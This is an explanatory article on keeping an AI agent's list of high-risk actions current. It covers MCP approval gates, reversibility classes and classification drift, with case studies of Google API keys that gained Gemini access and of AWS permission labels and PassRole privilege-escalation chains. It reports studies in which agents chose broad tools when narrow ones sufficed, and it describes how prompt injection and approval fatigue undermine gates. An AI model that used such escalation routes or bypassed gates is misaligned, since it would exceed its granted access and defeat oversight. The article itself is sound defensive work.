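# Keeping an AI agent's list of high-risk actions current as products evolve

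## What a high-risk list contains and how it goes out of date

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out through other software. It might read a calendar, edit a file or issue a refund. Companies that use agents have to decide which steps an agent may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. The record of those decisions is the agent's high-risk list. Some companies write it down as a policy file or a page of settings, while in others it exists only as the defaults and prompts in force.

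Whoever writes the list rates each operation by what the software can do at the time. The software then changes, often because a different company updates it, but the entry stays the same. Classification drift is the growing mismatch between an operation's recorded risk and what the operation can now do.

### How an agent reaches a service

An API operation is a request that a program can send to a service such as a mail host or a cloud database, for example "send message" or "delete volume". A tool (called an action in some products) is an operation plus a name and description that let an agent find and call it. The publisher is the company or developer that builds and changes the operations. The agent platform is the product that runs the agent and controls when to ask, allow or block. A customer administrator sets an organisation's rules for that platform.

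The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. One part of the standard, *Tools* (2026), covers how platforms list and call tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved. The platform requests a list of tools from the mail company's server, which returns each tool's name, description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The model picks "send email" and fills in the call's arguments, which are the recipient, subject and text. The platform passes the call to the server, which sends the message.

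Before acting on a request, the server normally checks a credential, such as a key or token. Credentials often carry scopes, or named bundles of permissions. *Scope*, a page of the OAuth.com guide to a widely used authorisation standard, describes them as a way to limit an app's access to a user's data. A token with only a "read mail" scope should not be able to send mail. Scopes can also affect which tools an agent sees, since an MCP server may show each caller only the tools that its credential permits.

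An approval gate stops an operation until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host, which is the agent platform, responsible for enforcing security policy and consent. The gate therefore fits naturally after the model chooses a tool and before the request leaves the platform. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts the controls that researchers and products use, and finds that runtime approval is the only category that pauses the agent so that a human can decide.

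The gate depends on what the platform knows about a tool, and MCP guarantees little of that information. Servers that support change notices should send one when their list of tools changes, but the notice carries no details, so the platform has to fetch the list again to find the difference. If a publisher rewrites the code behind "send email" but leaves the name and description alone, the list stays the same and no notice is due. Publishers may also add annotations that label a tool "read-only" or "destructive", but platforms must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server.

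### What makes an operation high-risk

Reversibility is the criterion worked out in most detail. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes and suggests a default policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changed | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify |
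| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery: disclosure, permanent destruction | Never alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Emailing a customer fails the last condition and belongs in R4, because the customer has read the message even if the sender deletes the stored copy.

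Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, putting 62.1% in R0 and 21.5% in R4. These labels are drafts and not very reliable. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Much of the disagreement was over what to assume about who might be watching and who could do the recovering. In their browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved plain-text draft in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tried, but not in Safari. The correct label for "close tab" therefore depends on the browser, and a company that changes its browser may need a different label.

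Reversibility does not measure how much harm an action does. A bank may return a mistaken payment within a week, but by then the company may have missed payroll. So lists usually treat money as a separate criterion, along with effects on other people, who did not choose to rely on the agent and may be unable to undo what it did.

Data sensitivity also needs separate treatment, because reading a salary file changes nothing and would count as R0. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades agents' actions in twelve classes, mainly by reversibility, and then raises the risk of a read-only agent according to the data it can reach. The top of its scale is for actions that enlarge an agent's own powers, such as granting credentials to another agent. I think changes to permissions belong there because they alter what every other entry on the list allows.

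### Three published schemes

In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises customers to sort agent actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions go ahead while the platform notifies an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit human approval. AWS recommends writing the tiers as machine-enforced policies at a gateway, so that the check happens before the agent acts and doesn't depend on someone consulting a document.

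Stanford University's guidance for its staff and students, *Know Your Risks*, is closer to a plain list. It requires human approval for external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and updates to systems of record. Stanford also assigns each AI system as a whole to a low, moderate or high tier, according to the data it touches, how freely it acts and how easily people can reverse the results. Owners must classify a system before deployment and update the classification as its capabilities change. High-tier systems get an annual review.

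*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels the tools and leaves the decision to separate rules. Each tool gets labels for its object (local, external or physical), action (read, write or execute) and sensitivity. Low sensitivity means negligible risk, moderate means the tool may affect the user's status or the system's integrity without direct harm, and high means possible irreversible harm, financial loss or danger to someone's safety. Two more labels show whether the tool's output contains personal information and whether it might contain malicious content. No label specifically marks a change of permissions.

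The schemes differ on how to treat an email to a customer. Stanford and AWS would both require approval. AWS's companion page, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, lists external communications, payments and deletions among the operations that need the strictest checks. Ji and colleagues rate sending email as only moderate, though one of their rules blocks it when the agent has just read highly sensitive personal data. AWS's guidance is also slightly inconsistent. Its three tiers let an agent make a small, reversible edit without review, while the companion page calls for one reviewer on every low-risk write.

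They also differ in how they handle operations that nobody has considered yet. Ji and colleagues' system allows any action that no rule matches, while Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats a call it does not recognise as irreversible unless a trusted annotation covers it. When a product keeps adding operations, this default may matter more than the wording of the tiers.

### One operation, many calls

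An agent can use the same operation to email a colleague about a meeting and to email 50,000 customers about a price rise, with only the arguments changed. A list with a single entry for "send email" will therefore either stop the agent at every routine email or let the mass mailing through.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on small language model agents, assigns risk to the call rather than the tool because a deletion with a narrow filter and one with no filter can fall in different tiers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case from the company's coding agent. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but the same command is a leak if the repository is public, so Anthropic's automated reviewer now checks the destination first.

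Ji and colleagues mostly avoid judging an action's arguments, because an attacker who has slipped instructions into text the agent reads may be able to choose those arguments. Administrators can still have the rules match patterns in arguments, for instance to permit email only to trusted domains. AWS combines fixed properties of the operation with signals about the request, such as its frequency and source. It wants the final decision to rest on deterministic rules, since text that manipulates the agent could also manipulate a language model that grades the request.

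Waghmare and Sufi's method is a workable compromise. A tool's entry starts at the class of its broadest effect. Ordered rules then lower the class for specific, narrow forms of the call, and a call that matches no rule keeps the higher class. For email, the entry would start at R4, and a rule might lower it when every recipient is inside the company. Each rule has to identify something that makes the call safe, not just the absence of an alarming keyword. Even a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can run functions that do more than read.

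Rules on arguments can also go out of date. An internal address may be a mailing list, and if somebody adds 50,000 customers to it, a call that sends email to that address will look the same as before.

### Four kinds of drift

The examples here are invented.

- **A new operation.** A mail service adds "send campaign", and the customer's list has an entry only for "send email".
- **An old operation with a new effect.** "Archive project" used to hide a project, and now it also deletes the project's files after 30 days.
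- **A credential with new reach.** A key that a company issued for reading calendars starts to open recordings of the meetings as well.
- **A new permission combination.** An agent that can already read customer records gains a tool for posting to public websites.

A new operation is the easiest of these to catch, because it appears in the tool list and a platform can compare today's list with yesterday's. A new effect may leave no trace there. It may not even come from the publisher: "delete volume" is recoverable while the customer keeps backups, and becomes irreversible on the day someone in the customer's own company switches them off. New reach hides in another place again, since the tool and its description can stay the same while the service behind them accepts an old key for more things. (Privilege creep, the build-up of permissions that an account no longer needs, is a related problem,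 but there someone did grant each permission on purpose.)

A list of high-risk actions can miss dangerous combinations even when every entry is correct. Reading customer records and posting to a website may each be fine, but an agent that can do both could leak the records. A March blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) observes that people often mix tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session. Splitting the work among agents does not help, because several agents can together carry out a composite action that none of them could perform alone (*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*). A reviewer also can't simply list the bad pairs, since the 536 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry form 143,380 pairs.

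A platform can track what has happened so far in the session. Waghmare and Sufi's guard moves any tool that can send data out to R4 once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list. In replays of recorded agent runs, the guard would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separates reads from writes. It added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. All eleven extra catches depended on treating a web request as a possible way for data to leave, so the result is stronger evidence for that one choice than for session tracking in general.

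### Two ways to get it wrong

A list can leave a dangerous operation ungated, or it can gate a harmless one.

A missing gate can let an agent do lasting damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved a permanent loss, and another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a small mess they fixed in a minute.

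Agents sometimes use powerful tools when they don't need them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated tasks, each offering three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. Six of eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks while a narrow one was still available. The better models stayed below 10%, but they used broad tools more often after narrow ones failed. GPT-5.2 used a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after one narrow tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. Newer models have since replaced several of these and may behave better, but it is still risky to leave an operation ungated on the assumption that the agent won't use it.

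Gating a harmless operation takes a few seconds of somebody's time, and the prompts add up. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. In a more informative experiment, the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published this while arguing for its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. I would not rely on the exact numbers, but neither of those facts easily explains the decline within a session.

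*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. Automatic approval contributed to the misuse in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, and they conclude that people turn prompts off because there are so many. Unnecessary prompts can therefore lead people to turn off the necessary ones too.

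This makes the cautious default for unlisted operations less safe than it seems. If new tools resemble the ones in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, about six in ten of the tools it stops will change nothing. A company that adopts the default has to classify new tools quickly, or its users will get used to clicking through prompts before a dangerous one appears.

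## Google API keys: a harmless credential that gained access to private data

In 2025 a security company found that thousands of Google API keys on public websites also worked for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Google had told customers for years that keys for uses such as showing a map were safe to publish. A change elsewhere in the owners' accounts gave the keys this access, without anyone having to edit the keys.

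### Why the keys were public

An API key on Google Cloud, Google's cloud computing platform, is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to link it to a project, which holds a customer's services and billing. Google explains on a help page that the key does not identify the caller, and that Google does not check whether the caller has permission for the operation. Customers therefore often used keys for public data.

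A map on a shop's website loads in the visitor's browser, which needs the key, so any visitor can find it in the page's source. Google told developers in its Maps documentation to put the key directly in the page, and wrote in the security checklist for Firebase, its toolkit for building apps, that Firebase keys "are not secret", as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported. The advice was sound for those uses. Firebase protects an app's data with separate controls that limit who can read it and check that requests come from the genuine app. A stranger who copied a Maps key could add to the owner's map bill but could not open private files with it.

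### How an old key came to open Gemini

A key's access depends on the list of services the customer has enabled in the project and the key's own list of allowed services, which Google calls API restrictions. A restricted key can access only the services on both lists. An unrestricted key can access every service enabled in the project, including any that someone enables years later. At the time, new keys were unrestricted by default.

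The Gemini API lets programs send prompts and files to Google's models. It accepted the same kind of key as Maps, but used it to authorize access as well as to identify which project to bill. Leon describes how this exposes existing keys in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. A developer creates a key for a map and publishes it on a website. Three years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project to try out a prototype. The published key now also works for Gemini, and Google doesn't warn the owner.

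Without breaking into the owner's systems, anyone who copied such a key could read files the owner had uploaded through the Gemini API and text stored there for reuse in later prompts. They could also charge their own AI use to the owner, or use up the owner's quota until legitimate programs stopped working.

A key restricted to Maps did not gain this access, so PPC Land's claim that every existing key in a project gained it is too broad.

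### The scan and the test of Google's own key

Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked credentials. The company searched about 700 tebibytes of data in the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that Gemini accepted. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies, recruitment firms and Google.

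One of Google's own keys was public before the Gemini API existed. Copies in the Internet Archive showed that it had been in the source of a public website for a Google product since at least February 2023. The page had no code that used generative AI. Truffle Security used the key to request the list of available models from the Gemini API, a test that Google had confirmed was within its rules, and received the list.

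That request shows that a key works, but not whether its project holds private files. According to the developer Simon Willison (2026), Truffle Security verified the other keys in the same way. The number of projects with private data at risk is therefore unknown. There were probably more than 2,863 working public keys, since the search covered only one crawl of the web and left out mobile apps. PPC Land reports that another security firm, Quokka, found more than 35,000 different Google keys in 250,000 apps, though some of those keys could not reach Gemini.

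Evidence of harm comes mainly from customers' accounts. The Hacker News (2026) reported a Reddit user's claim that a stolen key had led to $82,314 in charges on 11 and 12 February 2026, compared with the usual $180 a month. It added that nobody yet knew whether attackers had exploited the flaw Leon described. Four months later, Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relayed further reports, including bills of $10,000 and $1 million. These amounts are unverified, and a thief could have obtained some of the keys in another way. The three accounts describe large bills but no stolen files.

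### From "intended" behaviour to a privilege escalation

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. The researchers objected, and by 1 December they had sent examples from Google's own websites. The next day Google changed the report's category from "Customer Issue" to "Bug", raised its severity and asked for the full list of keys.

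By 12 December Google had a plan and had begun to block exposed keys from Gemini. On 13 January 2026 it rated the flaw a "Single-Service Privilege Escalation, READ", meaning that a credential had gained read access to data in one service. It was still working on the root cause on 2 February. Truffle Security's 90-day disclosure period ended on 19 February, and Leon's account appeared on 25 February.

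Google had a reasonable case for its first answer, since each part of the system worked as designed. Customers could restrict any key to the services it needed, and Google reminded them in the Maps documentation to do so before using a key in production. The console also warned about unauthorised use when someone created an unrestricted key. A customer who limited a key to Maps was safe from this problem, whatever services the project enabled later. Someone in the customer's organisation, not Google, enabled Gemini.

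This argument is weak because the customer made the two decisions at different times and for different reasons. When a developer left a Maps key unrestricted, the risk was a larger map bill. The colleague who enabled Gemini may never have heard of the key. Google had also advised customers to restrict their keys but left them unrestricted by default, and had told customers that the keys didn't need to be kept secret. If some of Google's own teams missed the connection, it was unrealistic to expect every customer to notice it.

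Leon calls the case a privilege escalation instead of a misconfiguration because the key was harmless when its owner published it and gained access only later. That seems right for the older keys, but it fits less well where a customer created an unrestricted key after enabling Gemini and then put it on a website. The scan total does not separate the two groups.

### What Google changed, and which old keys it covered

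At first Google focused on finding leaked keys and making the settings for new ones safer. PPC Land (2026) found that in the days after publication, the Firebase checklist and the Maps documentation still had no warning about Gemini. Google Cloud sent customers a notice about long-lived credentials around then, but PPC Land describes it as general advice about industry-wide patterns rather than a warning about a specific flaw.

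The main technical changes came between May and September. The dates below come from Google's documentation, Truffle Security's follow-up and a guide by the security vendor Abbi Labs, *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026).

| Date | Change | Existing keys affected |
|---|---|---|
| From December 2025 | Google blocks leaked keys from Gemini | Those it finds |
| 7 May 2026 | Gemini rejects unrestricted keys that have long been out of use | Dormant unrestricted keys |
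| 28 May 2026 | Google's AI Studio issues a new type of key, limited to Gemini by default | None |
| By 19 June 2026 | The Cloud console requires at least one API restriction on a new key | None |
| 19 June 2026 | Gemini rejects all unrestricted keys of the old type | All unrestricted keys |
| September 2026 (planned) | Gemini rejects all keys of the old type | Restricted keys too |

Old keys were covered, but the general block came 210 days after the first report. Customers kept reporting abuse in the meantime. For example, the forum post *Unexpected Gemini API charges reported* (2026) describes unauthorised requests on 25 April through an unrestricted key that Firebase had created automatically. Google's own systems flagged the activity.

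That account is hard to reconcile with Firebase's statement that in May 2024 it restricted all the unrestricted keys it had created for customers. Firebase may have missed this key, somebody may have removed the restriction later, or the customer may have misread the setting.

The clean-up also left a gap. Firebase restricted each existing key to the services that Firebase apps need, plus any others the project had enabled at the time. A public key in a project that already used Gemini would therefore have kept its access to Gemini, now as an explicit permission. The block of 19 June would not stop such a key, because Google continued to accept old-type keys with explicit restrictions. A company can make the same mistake if it turns current access into an approved list without checking each entry.

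Rejecting all old-type keys in September would have closed this gap. It is unclear whether Google did so on schedule. Abbi Labs' guide, updated on 29 November, mentions only the rejection of unrestricted keys.

Owners also had trouble acting on Google's warnings. Before the June deadline, Google told some customers by email that their project contained at least one unrestricted key but didn't identify it. In the forum thread *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong* (2026), a recipient describes checking every project in the organisation and finding only restricted keys. A separate email about publicly accessible keys did list the key concerned.

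In a short announcement of the block, Google (2026) told owners to restrict existing keys to the Gemini API. Doing that to a Maps key on a public page would break the map and still let anyone who copied the key use Gemini. In its fuller documentation, Google correctly tells owners to leave Gemini off a shared key's list of allowed APIs and create a separate key for Gemini.

The June block protects only Gemini. As Abbi Labs points out, an old unrestricted key still works for every service enabled on its project, "including ones you enable later". Most of these services may be harmless with a public key, and Yankulin, in *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, confirms that the console no longer lets customers create entirely unrestricted keys. But if Google lets ordinary keys open another sensitive service, the old unrestricted ones could gain access to that as well. (Firebase has meanwhile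 tightened a neighbouring route. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reports that apps calling Gemini through Firebase would have to prove they are genuine from that date, though developers could delay this until 21 January 2027.)

### Which event should have prompted a review

The only edit was to the project's list of enabled services. The key's characters, its settings and the website's code all stayed the same. A review that starts when someone edits a key would therefore have missed this change, and a tool that checks new code for leaked secrets would have had no new code to check. Anyone who inspected the old page would have found a key that Google said was safe to publish.

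Google could first have caught the problem when it decided which keys the Gemini API would accept. It did not have to accept API keys, since many Google Cloud services don't. A reviewer at that point could have asked where customers kept their existing keys and learned from Google's own instructions that they were on public web pages. Requiring a new type of key from the start would have protected every customer, but it would have added a step for developers who wanted to try Gemini quickly.

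The next chance to reclassify keys came each time a customer enabled Gemini. I think this should have triggered reclassification, because it changed what a particular key could access while someone was present to make a decision. Google's systems held the project's keys and their restrictions, so the console could have listed the unrestricted keys and let the customer choose which should work with Gemini. Better still, Google could have blocked all unrestricted keys from Gemini until the owner opted in. People enable new services far less often than agents ask for permission, so one more question here would add little to the approval fatigue described earlier.

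Neither Google nor the customer had all the relevant information at that point. Google knew which keys would gain access but would have had to search to learn which were on public websites. The customer could find that out, but the people who knew might be on a web team that had no part in the Gemini prototype. This split makes it harder to decide who should be responsible for the classification.

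A later signal was also available from a Google Cloud metric, described by Yankulin, that counts requests by key and service. A customer could use it to raise an alert when a key that has only ever loaded maps first calls Gemini. A stranger may already be reading files by then, so the alert works better as a backup.

The same problem can affect an agent's high-risk list. Suppose a company gives an agent a Maps key for looking up addresses and rates the tool as read-only. If an employee then enables Gemini in the same project, the address tool still does only what its entry describes. But if the agent can also write and run its own code, it could use the key to read the company's Gemini files or spend the company's money.

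To catch this, the company needs a record of every service that each of the agent's credentials can reach, updated whenever the project's enabled services change. On Google Cloud, the customer can build this record by combining an inventory of keys and their restrictions with the project's list of enabled services. When a key gains access to another service, the company should review the risk rating of every tool that lets the agent use that key freely, even if the tool itself hasn't changed.

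## AWS permissions: risk labels on single operations and the combinations they miss

AWS labels each permission on its cloud platform by the kind of access it gives. A company that lets an agent work in its AWS account could start a high-risk list from those labels instead of rating thousands of operations itself. But some of the most powerful permissions have mild labels, and a label on one permission can't show what that permission allows when combined with another.

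### What the five access levels mean

AWS controls access through policies, documents that list what a person or program may do. A policy grants permissions, which AWS calls actions. Most actions have the same name as the API operation they allow, though some operations need several permissions. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* defines five levels. Most of the examples below come from S3, AWS's file storage service, which keeps files in containers called buckets.

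| Access level | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | Seeing that something exists, without its contents | List the files in a bucket |
| Read | Reading contents and settings | Download a file |
| Write | Creating, changing or deleting | Upload a file |
| Permissions management | Controlling who has access | Change a bucket's access policy |
| Tagging | Changing only the tags on a resource | Tag a role |

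AWS assigns the access levels and publishes them in a service-by-service reference to help customers understand how much access a permission gives. The AWS console shortens a long policy to a summary such as "Full: List, Read; Limited: Write". AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor any policy that includes the Permissions management level.

AWS also publishes the labels in a machine-readable format, where changes can take up to 24 hours to appear. A company could check it daily and send every new permission to a reviewer.

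The levels don't account for reversibility or data sensitivity. Creating a user and deleting one are both Write, and downloading a logo and downloading the payroll are both Read, so a company still has to assess those itself.

*Unwanted Permissions that may impact security when using the ReadOnlyAccess policy* (Montoro, 2022) put the number of AWS permissions at over 12,000, and AWS has kept adding to them. Sonrai Security's *Oct Recap* (2025), a monthly round-up of powerful new permissions, covers additions in six services. The *Sept Recap* includes one that can suppress warnings from AWS's threat-detection service. Sonrai sells a product that restricts such permissions, so it has an incentive to overcount them, but the round-ups show that powerful permissions arrive in ordinary product updates.

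### Labels that understate a permission

The labels are least reliable in Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS service that controls users and their permissions. In AWS's table for IAM, editing the policy of a role counts as both Permissions management and Write. These three permissions are only Write:

- **CreateAccessKey** makes a new credential for a user, who may be someone other than the caller.
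- **AddUserToGroup** gives a user all the permissions of a group.
- **PassRole** lets its holder hand a set of permissions to a service.

The first label seems inconsistent with AWS's own definition of permission management in its machine-readable reference, which includes changes to "access credentials". The labels for an account's password rules are also odd. Deleting the rules is labeled Permissions management, but updating them is labeled only Write, even though an update could weaken them almost as much.

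If a company follows AWS's advice and requires approval only for Permissions management actions, an agent with the AddUserToGroup permission could add its own user to the administrators' group without approval.

AWS is stricter about PassRole in its *Policy evaluation guidelines*, which set rules for templates that grant temporary access. The guidelines classify PassRole as a sensitive action and require templates to limit it to specific resources or conditions. A customer who relies on the access level won't see this classification.

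Other developers have noticed wrong labels. In Policy Sentry, Salesforce's open-source tool for writing AWS policies, developers added a way to override AWS's access levels, along with a starting set of corrections. They wanted to stop depending on "incorrect AWS documentation", according to the release note in NewReleases' *github salesforce/policy_sentry 0.5.0*. Such corrections help, but somebody has to maintain them as AWS changes its labels.

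### When AWS changes a policy that customers already use

Customers can write their own policies or use ones that AWS maintains, which they cannot edit. When AWS changes one of its policies, the change applies to every user and role that has it. AWS says it is most likely to change a policy when it launches a service or adds operations to an existing one.

The best-known example is ReadOnlyAccess, which covers reading across most of AWS. Some customers wanted AWS to update it faster. Alestic's *AWS IAM "ReadOnlyAccess" Managed Policy Is Missing Features* (2015) describes a colleague who used a read-only role for safety and couldn't look at newly announced services because AWS had not yet added them to the policy. Alestic's *AWS IAM "ReadOnlyAccess" Managed Policy Is Too Permissive (For Us)* (2015), from the same month, objects that the policy let the company's read-only roles read sensitive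 data, when the company wanted them only to see which resources existed.

AWS has revised its ReadOnlyAccess policy nearly twice a month since August 2021, up from about once a month over the previous year and a half. SpecterOps' *AWS ReadOnlyAccess* (2021) puts the policy at version 61 in February 2020 and version 78 in August 2021. AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess* page shows version 185, dated 18 May 2026. Some revisions may be trivial, but a customer who reviewed version 78 has since received 107 more.

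SpecterOps, a security company, shows how one revision could undo a customer's restriction. In its example, an invented company gives ReadOnlyAccess to a role that many employees share. An engineer notices that the role can list every user and policy in the account, and adds a rule that denies all access to IAM. The rule works because a denial in AWS always overrides a permission. Then AWS adds to ReadOnlyAccess a permission to search the records of AWS Config, a service that tracks how a customer has set up its resources. Those records include the IAM policies, so employees can now read the policies through Config.

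The company is fictional, but AWS did make that change in February 2020. It affected only customers who used Config, which is off by default. A correct label would not have helped them, because the new permission only allowed reading. The change added a second way to get the information after the engineer had blocked the first.

AWS has also added a permission by mistake. For about eight and a half hours in December 2021, a policy for its automated support systems included permission to read customers' S3 files. AWS reversed the change and said that nobody could have used the permission, because only tightly controlled internal systems could take on the role the policy applied to, and they had no means of opening the files (AWS, 2021). Even so, AWS's review before release had missed a data permission.

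The name "read-only" can be misleading even when a policy doesn't change. Montoro found at least 41 permissions in ReadOnlyAccess that could expose data improperly. Tenable's *Keep Your S3 Safe from CloudTrail Auditors* describes a narrower AWS policy for reading activity logs that also allowed access to data. Tenable doubts that many customers would check what a policy with such a name allows.

SpecterOps recommends writing policies by hand that grant only what a role needs. New permissions then stay blocked until somebody adds them. This causes the inconvenience in Alestic's first complaint, but that seems acceptable for an agent because it can report the failure and wait. If it had unexpected access, it might use it.

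Hand-written policies can still grant new permissions over time if they contain wildcards. For example, "ssm:Get*" covers every Systems Manager permission whose name begins with "Get", including any that AWS adds later.

### PassRole and the power of a combination

A role is a set of permissions that a person, program or service can take on temporarily. For example, if a server has to read files from S3, whoever sets it up gives it a role that allows this. AWS first checks that that person has the PassRole permission for the role.

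AWS explains the danger with a user called Alice, who is not allowed to use S3. If Alice can pass a role with S3 access to a service, the service can work with S3 on her behalf. AWS warns customers not to let users pass roles that have more permissions than the users should have.

Alice also needs permission to create something that runs with the role, such as a server. With only PassRole, she has nothing to give the role to, and if she can only start servers, they run without extra powers. With both permissions, she can use the powers of any role on the permitted list that the service can take on. If one of those is an administrator role, she is in effect an administrator.

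PassRole is awkward to put on a high-risk list because it is a permission that AWS checks during other operations, not an operation that programs call. It has no entry of its own in AWS's activity log, so a company that builds its list from the operations its agent calls will find "create function" and "launch server" but not "pass role". The role appears only as an argument in those calls. An approval gate would have to read that argument, and could let the call through when the role is on an approved list.

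Customers can set a similar limit in the policy by naming the roles a user may pass and the services that may receive them. In most cases, AWS advises against letting a user pass every role, because this risks unintended privilege escalation.

Even a narrow limit can go out of date. Suppose an agent may pass only a role called "report job", which reads sales figures. A colleague later gives that role access to customer records for a different project. The agent can now reach those records, though nobody has changed its policy, its tools or any AWS label.

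### From 21 catalogue entries to more than 65

In 2018 the security testing firm Rhino Security Labs published *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation*, a list of 21 ways someone with few permissions could gain more, and in the worst case full control. The list built on earlier work by the security company CyberArk, and Rhino later added three more methods. Some methods need only one permission, such as the right to rewrite one's own policy, and others combine two or three.

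In 2021, the researcher Seth Art built a set of practice environments covering 31 methods of AWS privilege escalation. In December 2025, Art's employer released a public catalogue of 65, described in Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025). Six months later, Art's *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026) reported more than a dozen new ones. An AI system generated candidates, and automated tests checked whether each worked, because language models also generate combinations that don't.

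New services account for part of the growth. The Datadog catalogue has entries for App Runner, which hosts web applications, and for a tool in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore that runs code for AI agents. Neither service existed in 2018. Both entries combine PassRole with permission to create something that runs code, as with Alice's server. Each new service of this kind can therefore make PassRole more powerful without any change to PassRole.

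The count still overstates how much AWS has changed. Some of the newer entries are old combinations that nobody had written down, and Datadog lists close variants separately. For example, deploying a single group of resources with a passed role and deploying several groups at once are separate entries.

Scanners that look for known combinations have trouble keeping up. The open-source tools that Datadog checked missed 27 of the 65 entries altogether. In April 2026, haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) compared five tools on 57 combinations and reported detection rates from 7% to 93%. The top scorer was cloud-audit, whose developer ran the comparison and acknowledges that 25 of the 57 combinations came from the tool's own catalogue.

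The results differ depending on where the combinations came from. On the 32 from an outside set, the rival scanner Prowler found 31 and cloud-audit found 28. On the other 25, cloud-audit found all of them and Prowler found six. A scanner can do very well on the combinations its developers know about and still do poorly on someone else's list.

### Why nobody can review every combination

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of operations. For *n* operations there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 sets of three. An agent with 20 operations therefore has:

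- 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs
- 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples

Twenty operations form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, which a reviewer would need about 22 hours to check at one minute each. Adding a twenty-first operation creates 20 more pairs and 190 more triples. The 12,000 permissions that Montoro reported in 2022 form about 72 million pairs and 288 billion triples.

Almost all of these combinations are harmless, and most agents will hold only a small share of the permissions. But a reviewer can't tell which combinations are dangerous without knowing what each service does with a role. Even a complete list of dangerous triples would miss a four-step route.

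### Computing what an agent can reach

A better method is to ask what an agent could gain by using all its permissions, one after another. In an invented example, a company has three roles, and its agent starts with the Report role.

| Role | Its own access | Other roles it can use | Everything it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Sales figures | Build | Sales figures, test servers, customer archive |
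| Build | Test servers | Backup | Test servers, customer archive |
| Backup | Customer archive | None | Customer archive |

Report can use Build because it may start a build job and pass the Build role to it. Build may take on Backup directly. As a graph, with an arrow wherever one role can use another, this is:

Report → Build → Backup → customer archive

A reviewer who checks the Report role for dangerous pairs will find PassRole together with "start build job". This pair leads to test servers, so the reviewer may reasonably approve it. The Build role holds the permission for the next step, so a review of Report doesn't cover the archive.

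A program can find it by following the arrows from Report. The program adds Build in the first round and Backup in the second. The third round adds nothing, so the program stops and collects everything the three roles can access. It has to follow each arrow only once, however many routes there are. With 100 roles, there can be at most 9,900 arrows between them.

Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) includes a similar chain in its practice environments. Only the last of three roles has direct access to a storage bucket, but the starting user and the other two roles can reach it indirectly.

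Calculating what the agent can reach also helps detect drift. Suppose that when the company approved the agent, Build could not use Backup, so the agent could reach only sales figures and test servers. If a colleague later lets Build use Backup, the archive will appear in the next calculation, even though the agent's own role hasn't changed. The company should therefore recalculate after any permission change in the account and compare the result with the one it approved.

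To draw the right arrows, the program needs a rule for every way that one role can gain another's powers, so it still needs a catalogue like Datadog's. If AWS launches a service that runs code and the program has no rule for it, an arrow will be missing. The program also has to include the new arrows that a role can create by editing policies. The advantage over a list of combinations is that each rule covers only one step, and the program works out the longer routes.

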